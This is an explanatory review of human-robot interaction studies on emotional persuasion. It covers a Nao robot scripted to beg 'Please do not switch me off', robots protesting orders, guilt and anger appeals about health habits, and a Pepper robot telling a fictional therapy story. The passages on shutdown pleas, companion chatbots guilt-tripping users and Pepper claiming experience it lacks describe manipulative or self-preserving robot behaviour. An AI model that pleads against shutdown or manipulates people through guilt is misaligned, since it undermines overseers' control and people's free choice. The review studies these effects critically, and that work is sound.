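Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people each spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot at the University of Duisburg-Essen. Nearly all were students, and their average age was 23. The researchers told them they were testing a new algorithm. Each participant worked with the robot to plan a week's activities, showing it cards for options such as swimming or a concert, and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator triggered the robot's scripted replies.

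With some participants the robot chatted socially, joking and talking about itself. If they chose pizza, for instance, it claimed it had once eaten one as big as itself. With the others it kept the conversation functional and answered the same choice with "You prefer pizza. This worked well."

Afterwards the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this choice before, though the experimenter had explained the button in passing. The robot then cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" to about half the participants and said it was scared that it would stay dark, while it said nothing to the rest.

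Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. The gap is 28 percentage points, though with groups this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 points. Most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off, so *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, overstates the result when it reports that participants kept the robot on.

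The next table splits the results by type of conversation. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that about a quarter of the 21 people who had the social conversation and heard the plea left the robot on. Nobody left it on after a social conversation when it didn't plead. The other two counts follow from the totals.

| Conversation | At the end, the robot | Left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
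|---|---|---|---|
| Social | pleaded | about 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Social | said nothing | none | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | pleaded | about 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | said nothing | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers expected the friendly conversation to protect the robot, but it had no reliable effect on whether people switched it off. Overall, people who switched the robot off took 10 seconds to do so after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The researchers timed the pause from the end of the plea, so the difference doesn't include the time the robot spent speaking.

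Most of that difference came from the functional robot. After a social conversation, the plea had no clear effect on how long people paused. In the functional group, the times varied so much (mean 14.4 seconds, standard deviation 15.4) that a few very slow people must have pulled the average up. The times also leave out the people who felt the plea most strongly, because anyone who left the robot on had no switch-off time.

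### The reasons people gave

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on to explain why in their own words, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they left it on because they had a free choice, two were curious whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. A 21-year-old man wrote, "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared." Another said he would have felt guilty turning it off.

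These answers support the idea that the plea worked through pity. But people wrote them afterward, and pity is a more flattering reason than confusion. The researchers also published reasons only for the people who left the robot on. Those who hesitated for a long time before switching it off might have described the moment quite differently.

### An earlier robot that nobody spared

Eleven years earlier, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, tried something similar at Eindhoven with iCat, the robotic cat's head later used to criticise people's washing machine settings. Participants played the colour-guessing game Mastermind with the robot for eight minutes. Its suggestions were either clever or poor, and it either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn.

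The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the instruction came, the robot began to beg, asking "You are not going to switch me off are you?" They switched it off with a dial, and its speech slowed as they turned it.

All 38 people whose data the researchers analysed switched the robot off. They hesitated for 34.5 seconds on average with the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds with the less clever, pushy one. Only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied widely, so the true average could be from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues warn that the results should be treated with great care. The experiment shows that people hesitate longer over a robot that has been pleasant and useful to them. It is often cited as evidence about begging, but the robot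 begged in every condition, so the results can't show what effect the plea had.

The two experiments differ most in what the experimenter said. In Eindhoven the instructions told people to switch the robot off, and nobody refused, although the robot would lose its memory. In Duisburg the experimenter said "if you would like to", and 30% refused after the plea. The robots and the wording of the pleas differed too, but the simplest explanation is that a robot's plea can sway people when the experimenter leaves the decision to them, but is too weak to overcome an instruction.

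Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Milgram's procedure, run by Bartneck, in which a robot took the learner's place. Every participant gave shocks of up to 450 volts, although many were uncomfortable and felt compassion for the robot. In the matching version with a human learner, 40% went that far.

### A robot that protests against an order

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University studied pleas because they expect people will sometimes give robots orders that the robots should object to, and they wanted to know whether an objection would make people reconsider. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), a small humanoid robot built a tower, and the participant then had to order it to knock the tower down. When the robot protested and showed distress, fewer people went through with the order than when it obeyed quietly, and people felt less comfortable giving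 the order.

Their follow-up studies tested which features of the protest affected people. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) compared a small humanoid with a robot that did not look human. In their initial results, the humanoid shape made no significant difference to what people did or to how much they thought the robot could act and decide for itself. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested whether people respond to the content of a protest or just to hearing a machine speak. They concluded that a protest needs words, but the words don't have to be spoken aloud.

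If written words are enough, a robot's plea can work without a tearful voice or a human body. The tower protest also included a justification, so people may have taken it partly as a reason. Someone who learns that the robot has just built the tower might suspect that the order is a mistake. "I am scared" gives no information about the order.

### Pity as a kind of pressure

A threat or a command tries to close off an option, while a plea leaves it open but changes how it feels to take it. The person can still press the button, and the robot can't stop them or punish them afterwards. But someone who ignores "I am scared" may feel cruel, which is less likely after standing up to a machine that says "Step aside!"

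A plea puts pressure on people, but the penalty for refusing is their own guilt or pity, not something the robot imposes, so they have no obvious target for anger. That would explain how a plea could push people towards the answer the robot asks for without provoking reactance.

On this account, a plea should work only on people who are willing to feel sorry for a robot, and some evidence supports this. In Duisburg, people with very negative attitudes towards robots switched the robot off equally fast whether or not it pleaded, while people with milder attitudes waited longer after a plea. According to *It was Tragic*, an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes also affected whether people switched the robot off at all. People with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request to stay on, and people with negative attitudes were more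 likely to turn it off.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that the plea worked by making refusal more upsetting, since people should then have found it harder to refuse a robot they liked. The social conversation made people like the robot more, but liking had no detectable effect on how long they hesitated, and they spared the friendlier robot no more often.

The claim about reactance also remains untested, because none of these experiments reports a measure of it or compares a plea with an order. Horstmann and colleagues compared a plea with silence, so "I would like to stay on" or even "Leave me on!" might have worked just as well. The plea was not especially gentle, since it opened with "No!" and told people what not to do.

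Reactance might even have helped the robot. Participants rated the experimenter's sentence about switching it off on a five-point scale from "request" to "free choice". The average was 2.9, and answers varied widely. Anyone who heard this sentence as a disguised order could have left the robot on partly to assert their independence, and three people explained their decision by saying the choice was theirs.

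A better test would keep the Duisburg set-up and vary only the robot's last line, comparing silence, a plain request, a practical reason such as unfinished saving, the plea, and an order. Participants would then answer questions about anger. Telling a rate of 30% from one of 15% reliably would take about 120 participants per line, more than Horstmann and colleagues had in the whole experiment.

### Surprise, novelty and faults

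Horstmann and colleagues attribute the long pauses after a functional conversation to surprise. A robot that had spent ten minutes recording answers suddenly said it was afraid, and people had to work out what to make of it. The social robot had been telling jokes and stories about itself, so its outburst was less of a shock. Surprise fits the times in the table better than pity, which should have been stronger for the robot people liked. The researchers add that people who are keen on technology may have waited out of curiosity about what the robot would do next. They had predicted the opposite pattern and came up with both explanations after seeing the data.

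Surprise explains why people paused better than it explains why some left the robot on, since only one of the 14 who did so mentioned being surprised. Plausibly, surprise made people stop and think, and some then felt sorry for the robot.

Novelty could strengthen both. None of the participants had switched off a Nao before, and each faced the choice only once. In the virtual kitchen, the difference between a polite robot and a commanding one disappeared by the second round. A plea might wear out faster, because people would see that a robot that says it is afraid every evening is fine every morning. Horstmann and colleagues' one-session experiment can't show whether this happens, but they suggest comparing people who switch a robot off after every session with people who never do.

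Participants may also have taken the plea for a malfunction, since they believed they were testing new software. Suspecting a fault could have led one person to switch the robot off and another to leave it on for fear of damaging it or losing the data, as the two who were afraid of doing something wrong may have done. A malfunction doesn't appear among the published reasons, but nobody asked the participants directly whether they thought the robot's fear was genuine, scripted or a bug.

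### What a plea costs the person

People gave up nothing by leaving the Nao on, since the session was over and no one was waiting for the robot, so even a little pity could be enough to persuade them. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a stronger test, in which people had a reason to ignore the robot's distress. The psychologist Marieke Wieringa let participants choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds.

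People will give up some of their own time to spare a machine that they know, on reflection, can't suffer. Wieringa also found that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretended to be in distress. She worries that companies will make money from this guilt, for instance with a virtual pet that owners have to pay to feed. A companion chatbot, which has no body, can also try to make users feel guilty by objecting when they say goodbye.

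Switching off the robot in Duisburg seems to have caused little distress. Participants' anxiety afterward averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had the social conversation liked the robot more, which in turn led them to report slightly more stress. Horstmann and colleagues did not report whether the plea itself raised stress, so this finding is better evidence about the effect of growing fond of a robot than about the effect of hearing it plead. On scales from 1 to 101, participants rated the decision fairly easy (75) and themselves fairly certain (75). Their scruples about switching the robot off averaged 39, but the answers varied widely, which suggests that some people were troubled and many were not. These averages also include participants who heard no plea.

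A robot may cause discomfort without begging. In *It was Tragic*, participants interpreted a robot's ordinary shutdown in dramatically negative terms. If people already find a shutdown sad, a plea may only draw attention to that feeling.

Several studies have returned to the subject since 2018, but none seems to have repeated the Duisburg experiment with the same wording and a larger sample, so the 30% figure is still based on 13 people. The work of Őrsi and colleagues comes closest, and it supports the Duisburg results on attitudes.

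Trust has received even less attention. Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Help Me?*, found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help, so a show of need doesn't have to damage trust and may build it. But asking a child for help is much milder than begging an adult for one's life, and the robot's need may have been easier to believe. The Duisburg participants answered their last questionnaire before the researchers explained the experiment, so nobody recorded what they thought of the robot once they knew its fear was scripted.

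## Guilt and anger over health habits and public rules

Besides pleading for sympathy, a robot can try to make people feel bad about their own conduct, such as having a sugary drink, sitting all afternoon or smoking in the wrong place. Designers of health robots seldom do this. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, lists only two studies in which the robot used negative feedback to motivate people. One robot asked "Can you even make it?" and the other said "That was a bad one." In twelve of the reviewed studies (31%), the robot explained the health consequences of a habit.

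### What guilt does between people

People feel guilty when they notice a gap between what they did and what they think they ought to do. Guilt is unpleasant, so they look for a way to relieve it. Advertisers arouse guilt and then offer a remedy, such as a product or a healthier choice. Kharub, Lwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages*, cite studies in which guilt appeals discouraged binge drinking and reduced consumption of sugary drinks.

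Strong, explicit guilt appeals are riskier than subtle ones. Someone who says "You should be ashamed of yourself" makes their purpose obvious, and the listener can escape the bad feeling by getting angry at the speaker and keeping the habit. In 2000, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled guilt experiments and found that more explicit appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less. If the same is true of robots, a robot that blames someone openly should make them feel guiltier but change their behavior less than one that hints at blame.

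Studies of couples and families have found similar effects. Researchers call deliberate attempts to influence someone else's health habits "social control". In *How Might Robots Change Us?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish positive social control, which means expressing liking or care or giving reasons, from negative social control, which means criticising, threatening, or making the person feel guilty or afraid. Between people, the positive kind tends to go with healthier behaviour, while the negative kind tends to go with ignoring the advice, hiding the habit or doing the opposite, apparently because it causes anger, resentment and reactance.

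These are mostly associations, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A wife who has hinted gently for a year with no result has more reason to start criticising, so her husband's resistance may be a cause of the criticism as well as an effect.

Closeness seems to help people accept comments about their habits. People in close relationships sometimes change a habit for the other person's sake, like a woman who stops smoking because her boyfriend complains about her breath. Xu and colleagues proposed that feeling close to a robot could likewise make its friendly advice work better and its criticism do less harm.

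### A warning at the vending machine

Kharub and colleagues tested a guilt appeal on 206 students at a university in Sydney. Each student imagined needing a pick-me-up on a hot afternoon and chose between two fictional energy drinks. An information sheet listed 10 grams of sugar and 50 grams of caffeine for ENERGISE, and 50 grams of sugar and 10 grams of caffeine for Hyped-Up. (The caffeine figures must be an error, since ten grams can be lethal.) A Nao robot, controlled by a hidden operator, then commented on the choice and suggested the other drink. The table shows what it said to students who had picked Hyped-Up, the sugary one.

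| Appeal | The robot's line |
|---|---|
| Guilt | "… high level of sugar intake can lead to type 2 diabetes and weight gain" |
| Humour | "What do you call a band with high levels of sugar? The Diabeatles …" |
| Non-emotional | "Hyped-Up has only 10 g of sugar and 50 g of caffeine" |

Students used seven-point scales to rate how credible the message was, how manipulative the robot seemed, their attitude and their intention to buy. They then said whether they wanted to switch drinks.

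Humour scored highest on all the ratings. On the manipulation scale, where a higher number means the robot seemed less manipulative, it averaged 5.05 against 4.67 for guilt (p = .034). For intention to buy, it averaged 4.48 against 3.72 (p = .006). These differences are modest, as the kind of message accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived manipulation and about 5% in intention to buy (calculated from the F statistics). Humour did not score reliably higher than the non-emotional message on any rating.

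About a quarter of the students who heard the guilt message switched drinks, more than in the other groups, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .576). Kharub and colleagues write both that guilt worked best at changing people's choices and that the type of message made no difference to those choices. Only the second claim fits the test result, but with about 69 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

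Reviewers raised the same problem in the paper's published reviews. One asked about the status of the switching hypothesis, because the paper called it supported but the test did not support it. Another wanted a comparison with a reminder from a family member or a notice board, because without one the robot's effect can't be separated from the message's. Kharub and colleagues did not add such a group.

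### Was it a guilt appeal?

The robot's guilt message mentions a disease and leaves listeners to infer that they have done something wrong. The robots in the twelve studies that explained health consequences did much the same. In a pilot test with 35 students, the guilt messages scored 4.06 out of 7 for guilt, barely above the middle of the scale. So the experiment tested a mild warning, the kind of appeal that should work best according to the human research. It shows little about a robot that says "Think what you are doing to your body."

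Kharub and colleagues attribute the weak result to the robot's body. Nao can giggle and cover its mouth, but it has a fixed face and a narrow range of tone, so they think it is better at telling jokes than conveying reproach. They add that people expect a robot to be fun and may suspect a trick when it turns serious. Both explanations are plausible, but the study used only one robot, so it can't test either.

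The results for intention to buy are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The messages were supposed to put people off a drink. If students were rating the drink they had just chosen, their lower intention to buy after the guilt message means that message worked, and their higher intention after the joke means the joke failed. In that case, humour would be the best appeal for a company selling drinks but could be the worst for a health department.

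The comparison has two further weaknesses. The students had to write a report, worth 10% of their course mark, saying which appeal the robot's message used and whether it was effective. People looking for the persuasive technique in a message will probably find it more manipulative than passers-by would. The published non-emotional lines also swap the sugar and caffeine figures given on the information sheet. If the robot spoke the lines as published, it contradicted what the comparison group had just read.

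Switching drinks also did little for anyone's health, because the robot offered the high-caffeine drink to people who had picked the sugary one, and vice versa. A student who took both of its warnings seriously should have refused both drinks, but that wasn't an option.

### Moving for the robot's sake or for one's health

A robot can appeal to a person's health, or to what the person's behaviour means for their relationship with the robot. The second appeal is closer to guilt because it suggests the person is letting someone down. Researchers at Eindhoven tested both, first on video and then in a laboratory.

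The video study, *Affective and Cognitive Reactions to Robot-Initiated Social Control of Health Behaviors* (2024), had participants watch a robot try to get someone to sit less. It compared positive with negative social control, and appeals to the relationship with appeals to health. The lines in the table are illustrations, not the robot's words.

| | About health | About the relationship |
|---|---|---|
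| Positive | "A short walk would do your back good." | "I'd love it if you got up and moved with me." |
| Negative | "You'll ruin your back, sitting like that." | "I'm disappointed that you're still sitting there." |

Positive strategies did better on every reported measure. People enjoyed them more, found them more appropriate, felt less threat to their freedom and had stronger intentions to sit less afterwards. Appeals to the relationship caused more negative feeling than appeals to health, seemed less appropriate, felt more threatening to people's freedom and weakened their intentions to sit less.

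In the laboratory experiment in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, 2025), 135 people played a game with a robot, which then tried to persuade them to stand up and move. Some heard about the consequences for the relationship and others about the consequences for their health. The relationship appeal kept people active longer than the health appeal, although viewers had disliked it on video.

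The two results can both be true. A viewer at home can decide without discomfort that a robot shouldn't talk about a relationship, while a participant who has just played a game with the robot and is standing in front of it may find it awkward to stop. If so, the extra activity reflects politeness or mild guilt, which may also be what the video study's viewers disliked. But the experiment did not compare positive with negative social control, so it can't show that making people feel guilty works better than encouraging them.

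Half of the participants came back for a second session. Xu wanted to know whether people would grow closer to the robot and respond more strongly as a result, but their relationship with it was no stronger the second time. Two short meetings may be too few to form an attachment.

Participants who felt more attached to the robot responded more actively to the health appeal. The theory about close relationships would predict at least as strong an effect for the relationship appeal, since it asks people to act for the robot's sake. One explanation is that health advice sounds more like concern, and less like a lecture, when it comes from someone we like than from a stranger. But the researchers did not assign people to feel attached, so those who warmed to the robot may have been more cooperative in general and would have moved more for anyone who asked.

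### An android that gets angry

Anger is a more open reproach. It shows people that the speaker thinks they have done wrong and minds. In *Negative Expressions by Social Robots and Their Effects on Persuasive Behaviors*, Ajibo, Ishi and Ishiguro (2025) had the android ERICA express anger in three video studies with online participants in the United States. ERICA looks like a woman, has synthetic skin, and can raise its eyebrows and move its lips.

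The first study, with 50 people, tested whether ERICA could seem angry. The researchers identified common gestures, such as pointing or spreading both arms, in recordings of angry speech and combined them with angry lines. Each gesture made ERICA seem angrier than its voice alone did. Spreading both arms suited an angry statement or disagreement better than pointing did. Participants always saw the version without gestures first, so part of the increase could come from hearing the same angry line again.

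In the second study, 98 people watched ERICA deal with someone breaking a rule. The three stories were about ignoring dietary advice, smoking where it is forbidden and ignoring COVID-19 guidelines. In each, ERICA first gave a polite reminder, which the person disregarded. Participants then saw ERICA respond in four ways, in random order. It asked politely again, gave reasons, showed displeasure or expressed anger. Participants rated how likeable, competent, appropriate and effective ERICA was, and how willing they would be to comply.

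| Story | Whom the conduct mainly harms | Response that viewers favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary advice | The person | No clear favourite |
| Smoking ban | Others too | Displeasure, ahead of anger |
| COVID-19 guidelines | Others too | Anger |

Ajibo and colleagues conclude that displeasure and anger are appropriate and effective when someone repeats a violation after a polite request, particularly if it harms other people. Harm is a reasonable explanation for the pattern, but viewers may also have accepted an angry robot because it was defending a rule. An adult can turn down dietary advice, while somebody has the right to enforce a smoking ban. A story about a harmless violation of a strict rule, such as walking on the grass in a park, could separate the two explanations. The timing may have mattered as well, since the ethics approvals date from August 2020 and May 2021, when many people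 were angry about the pandemic guidelines.

The study's design also doesn't fully support the claim about escalation. Every version followed a polite reminder, so the study shows which second step viewers prefer after the first has failed. It can't show that the polite reminder made the anger acceptable, because nobody saw ERICA start with anger. The virtual kitchen experiment varied the order, and a polite opening improved the robot's ratings at first but did not reliably change how many people stepped aside.

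### Judging a scolding from outside

Participants in the three studies watched a robot tell off someone else. Their ratings show what onlookers think of an angry robot, but none of the studies measured whether smokers put out their cigarettes. One of the paper's reviewers objected that subjective results alone were not enough. Ajibo and colleagues acknowledge that people can react differently to a video than to a robot in the room.

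Onlookers and offenders have different interests. Someone who dislikes breathing smoke may be pleased to see a smoker scolded, while the smoker feels the anger and perhaps reactance. In the station cleaning robot study, participants imagined being the target, and far fewer said they would move after a public scolding than after public thanks. Viewers rated their willingness to comply by imagining themselves in the offender's place, but non-smokers give up nothing by saying they would stop smoking.

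Personality makes this gap more important. Ajibo and colleagues used twenty questions to measure compliance awareness, meaning how much people value following social norms, medical advice and public rules. They also measured agreeableness, or courtesy and sympathy. Viewers high in compliance awareness or low in agreeableness liked the displeased and angry robot more and thought it more competent. So the people who most approve of the scolding care most about the rules and are probably the least likely to receive it, while rule-breakers are more likely to come from the group that found it inappropriate.

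The researchers treat the two traits almost as opposites, so that low compliance awareness counts as roughly the same as high agreeableness. But the correlation between them was −0.41, so they share only about 17% of their variation. Many people must be both agreeable and strict about rules, and the analysis doesn't show what they would think of an angry robot.

### The same script from a smaller robot

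In the third study, 100 people compared ERICA with CommU, a small, child-like robot that can't change its facial expression. Both robots used the same script and similar gestures in the diet and smoking stories. As before, viewers rated the displeased and angry versions lower in the diet story than in the smoking story.

Viewers generally preferred politeness from CommU and reasons from ERICA. They found displeasure more fitting from CommU and the angriest response, which the researchers call authoritative, more fitting from ERICA. Their willingness to comply followed the same pattern. Ajibo and colleagues suggest that ERICA's size and human likeness give it more authority, so anger suits it, whereas a small robot can show that it is upset but looks out of place giving orders.

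The competence ratings do not fit this account. In the smoking story, viewers thought ERICA more competent when it was displeased and CommU more competent when it was authoritative, the reverse of the pattern for appropriateness. Real encounters with robots also give the account little support. In the radar experiment, people did no more extra practice for a robot about six feet tall than for a modified vacuum cleaner.

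This study and the second may also be less independent than they look, because many of the same online workers may have taken part in both. Both samples ranged in age from 21 to 77, with averages of 37.7 and 37.6 years and nearly the same share of men.

The robotic cat's head that criticised wasteful washing machine settings changed what people did, but those participants had accepted the goal of saving energy. A smoker who has ignored a polite request either doesn't share the robot's goal or doesn't care about it enough to act. Research on negative social control suggests that anger would make some of these smokers hide the cigarette, or light another after the robot leaves.

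A reviewer also asked Ajibo and colleagues to discuss who is responsible when a robot scolds someone, and the stress it could cause vulnerable people. They replied that this was beyond the scope of their work. Yet they suggest using their findings in robots that correct children's behaviour at home, and in robots that persuade elderly patients to keep to their care routines when no human carer is present. A patient who skips a care routine mainly harms herself, like the person in the story who ignored dietary advice. Even the onlookers in that story did not clearly favour an angry robot.

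## A robot therapist's emotional story against its list of reasons

A patient has to accept a robot as a carer before it can correct their habits. In *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021) had a Pepper robot argue that robots should work as psychologists. They wanted to know whether its speech could backfire by turning people against the idea, not just fail to persuade them.

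### Matching the appeal to the attitude

Some attitudes rest mostly on feelings and others mostly on beliefs. One person may dislike dogs because they frighten him, and another because of the vet's bills. The matching hypothesis in psychology holds that emotional appeals work better on feeling-based attitudes and arguments work better on reason-based ones. A mismatched appeal may even move people away from the view it promotes. Alam and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people who prefer logical information responded very well to a factual message, while an emotional one backfired.

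Alam and colleagues predicted that a robot's sad story would persuade people with feeling-based attitudes and that its list of reasons would persuade people with reason-based ones. Nobody had tested this with a robot. They also predicted that, among people with reason-based attitudes, the story would reduce trust in the robot more than the reasons would.

Participants watched a video of about a minute in which the robot Pepper gave one of two speeches. In the emotional story, Pepper speaks as a therapist whose patient, Lisa, became severely depressed after losing her baby. Lisa rocks a toy doll in place of the child, and her first two counsellors have given up on her. Pepper ends by saying it "cannot let anyone suffer through this terrible agony". Unlike the robot that begged people not to switch it off, Pepper asks for pity for someone else. But Lisa is fictional, so Pepper claims experience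 it doesn't have.

In the other speech, Pepper says it is training to be a therapist and gives four reasons. It is immune to patients' moods, whereas 62% of about 400 psychologists in one survey described themselves as depressed. It stays calm during outbursts, it can detect depression from conversation, and it aims to tailor treatment to each patient's age, gender and personality.

### Sorting people by what they wrote

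Alam and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Before the video, participants rated robot psychologists and wrote what they thought of them. The first author then classed written answers that weighed pros and cons as reason-based, and those that expressed fear, anger, disgust or concern as feeling-based. Answers that rejected the idea outright, mentioned self-interest or only asked questions also counted as feeling-based.

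The researchers dropped eight people who had simply said they liked or disliked the idea. Of the remaining 115, about 70% had feeling-based attitudes.

Each participant rated robot psychologists on four scales: positive to negative, like to dislike, good to bad, and desirable to undesirable. Each scale ran from −3 to +3, so the total ran from −12 to +12. The researchers then calculated

change = total after the speech − total before the speech

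A change of −4 means a person moved down one step on every scale, for example from mildly positive to neutral. The largest possible change is 24 points in either direction. The researchers call this a change in trust, but the scales measured people's general opinion of robot psychologists, not whether they would confide in one.

### The published result

The effect of the speech depended on the kind of attitude (F(1, 111) = 6.22, p = .014). This interaction accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people changed (partial eta squared, calculated from F).

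Alam and colleagues then separated participants whose opinion had fallen from the rest. Among people with reason-based attitudes whose opinion fell, the average drop was 7.11 points after the story, or nearly two steps on every scale, and 3.25 points after the reasons, or less than one step (p = .04). Among people with feeling-based attitudes whose opinion did not fall, the story raised it by 5.29 points and the reasons by 2.20 (p = .009). The researchers conclude that an emotional appeal backfires on people with reason-based attitudes and that reasons are safer for them.

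### Risers and fallers

Splitting people in this way groups them by the outcome that the speeches were supposed to affect. The average change among people whose scores fell must be negative, even if the speech did nothing and people just answered a little differently the second time. The split also ignores how many people's scores fell, so it can make the better of two speeches look worse.

In an invented example, ten people hear speech A. Five people's scores fall by 1 point and the other five's fall by 9, so the average fall is 5 points. If the same people had heard speech B, the first five scores would not have changed and the others would still have fallen by 9. Speech B does less harm, but it appears to backfire almost twice as badly when the average includes only people whose scores fell, because their average fall is 9 points.

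Random assignment makes the people who heard the story comparable to those who heard the reasons, but it doesn't make the people who fell afterward comparable across the two groups.

The published averages and test statistics are enough to calculate the size of each group and recombine the two halves. The recombined figures reproduce the published interaction.

| Attitude and speech | People | Fell | Average change among those who fell | Average change among the rest | Average change, everyone |
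|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling-based, story | 39 | 22 | −4.23 | +5.29 | −0.1 |
| Feeling-based, reasons | 42 | 22 | −5.23 | +2.20 | −1.7 |
| Reason-based, story | 16 | 9 | −7.11 | +0.71 | −3.7 |
| Reason-based, reasons | 18 | 8 | −3.25 | +2.60 | 0.0 |

The 7.11 figure comes from nine people and the 3.25 figure from eight. "The rest" must also include people who didn't change. Changes come in whole points, so the group's average couldn't be 0.71 if everyone in it had risen.

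When everyone is counted, the main finding is smaller but remains. Among people with reason-based attitudes, scores fell by 3.7 points after the story, nearly one step on every scale, and did not change on average after the reasons. An ordinary test on the recombined figures gives p ≈ .02 for this difference, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to nearly seven points.

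The evidence is weaker for people with feeling-based attitudes. Their average hardly changed after the story and fell by 1.7 points after the reasons, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ .19). At most, the story put these people off less than the reasons did, without winning them over.

### Nobody was won over on average

After hearing Pepper, 61 of the 115 participants thought less of robot psychologists, and the average score did not rise in any of the four groups. Men's average score fell by 0.21 points and women's by 2.43. Alam and colleagues describe the men as more influenced by the robot, but the men's scores barely changed. The paper also concludes that a robot's spoken appeals can persuade people to trust it with their mental health, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in average scores.

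The experiment had no group that rated the idea twice without hearing a speech, so it can't show why opinions fell. Pepper's arguments may have put participants off, but participants may also have thought harder about robot therapists after seeing one, or simply given lower ratings the second time. The missing group matters less for comparing the two speeches, since any such drift should have affected both.

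### Who counted as reasonable

The sorting of attitudes is the weakest part of the study. The first author repeated it a month later and agreed with her earlier decisions 98% of the time, so she was consistent, but someone else might have sorted the answers differently. The paper also doesn't report whether she knew which speech each person had heard or how their ratings had changed. The smallest group had 16 people, so one person whose ratings fell by 12 points accounts for 0.75 points of the 3.7-point average.

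The rules are also open to question. The researchers classed asking how a robot without emotions could connect with a patient as feeling-based, although it is a fairly good argument. They excluded "I don't like it", which is about as close to pure feeling as an answer can get. In practice, the reason-based group consisted of people who saw two sides to the issue.

These people may have started near the middle of the scale, with room to move down. People who rejected the idea outright went into the feeling-based group and probably started near the bottom, where their scores could hardly drop. The apparent difference between reason and feeling could therefore partly be a difference between undecided people and people who had already made up their minds. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two speeches within the reason-based group, because those people were randomly assigned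 to a speech.

### Two speeches, two accents

The speeches differed in voice as well as content. When 24 people read the scripts next to a picture of Pepper, they found the story no more moving than the reasons, and the reasons no more logical than the story. In later tests with synthetic voices, using a British voice for both speeches made no difference. With an Indian voice for both, people found the story slightly more moving (60 against 50 out of 100, p = .05). Using a British voice for the story and an Indian voice for the reasons made no difference.

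For the main experiment, the researchers gave the story the Indian voice and the reasons the British one, partly because research suggested that listeners hear standard accents as more intelligent and other accents as warmer. As intended, participants rated the story as more emotional than the reasons (42 against 24 out of 100) and the reasons as more logical than the story (72 against 63), though the difference in logic was smaller.

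Any effect of the story could therefore be an effect of the accent, since some American listeners may have trusted a therapist with an Indian accent less. To explain the interaction, however, the accent would have had to put off mainly people with reason-based attitudes rather than those with feeling-based ones. That is possible, but what Pepper said is a more natural explanation.

Another explanation has little to do with emotion. Lisa is still in despair at her tenth session, so the story gives no evidence that the robot has helped her. Someone who has just weighed the pros and cons of robot therapists might notice this and rate the idea lower. *Affective-cognitive Matching in Persuasion*, a chapter in a handbook on personalized persuasion, notes that matching makes a message more persuasive only if the message is already strong. A better test would include a moving story about a patient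 who recovers and a dry report of the same case.

As a possible cause, Alam and colleagues suggest that one network of brain regions handles social and emotional tasks, another handles analysis, and each suppresses the other, so a person thinking analytically processes an emotional story poorly. They measured no brain activity and say the idea needs testing.

This result from 34 people is plausible but fragile. Compared with a list of reasons, a robot's sad story probably lowered the opinions of people who had been weighing the question. Nothing in the data suggests that either speech improved opinions on average.

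### Later tests with chatbots

No later experiment seems to have repeated this one with a robot, but researchers have tested related ideas with chatbots. For a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had 632 Americans rate on a nine-point scale whether people should be able to buy and sell kidneys legally. Most then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation by appealing to overall benefit, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. A control group wrote down their own views instead.

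Opinions rose after all four kinds of argument and did not change in the control group. The two rational kinds raised them by an average of 0.55 points, and the two intuitive kinds, emotion and story, by 0.58. Sheen had also asked people whether they usually decide by reasoning or by intuition. Intuitive people did not respond more to the intuitive arguments (r = −.04), and people who favour reasoning did not respond reliably more to the rational ones (r = .10).

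This study was much larger than the one with Pepper, had a control group and a preregistered plan, and found no benefit from matching. But it matched the argument to a person's general style, whereas Alam and colleagues matched it to the basis of one particular attitude. Someone who reasons carefully about money may still have a gut dislike of robot therapists. Kidney markets are also unfamiliar to most people, so few participants may have had firm attitudes for the argument to clash with.

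In another master's thesis, *The impact of analytical and intuitive appeals*, Santos (2022) studied product recommendations from a chatbot. Intuitive descriptions persuaded intuitive thinkers more, as predicted, but the study did not find the predicted advantage of analytical descriptions for analytical thinkers.

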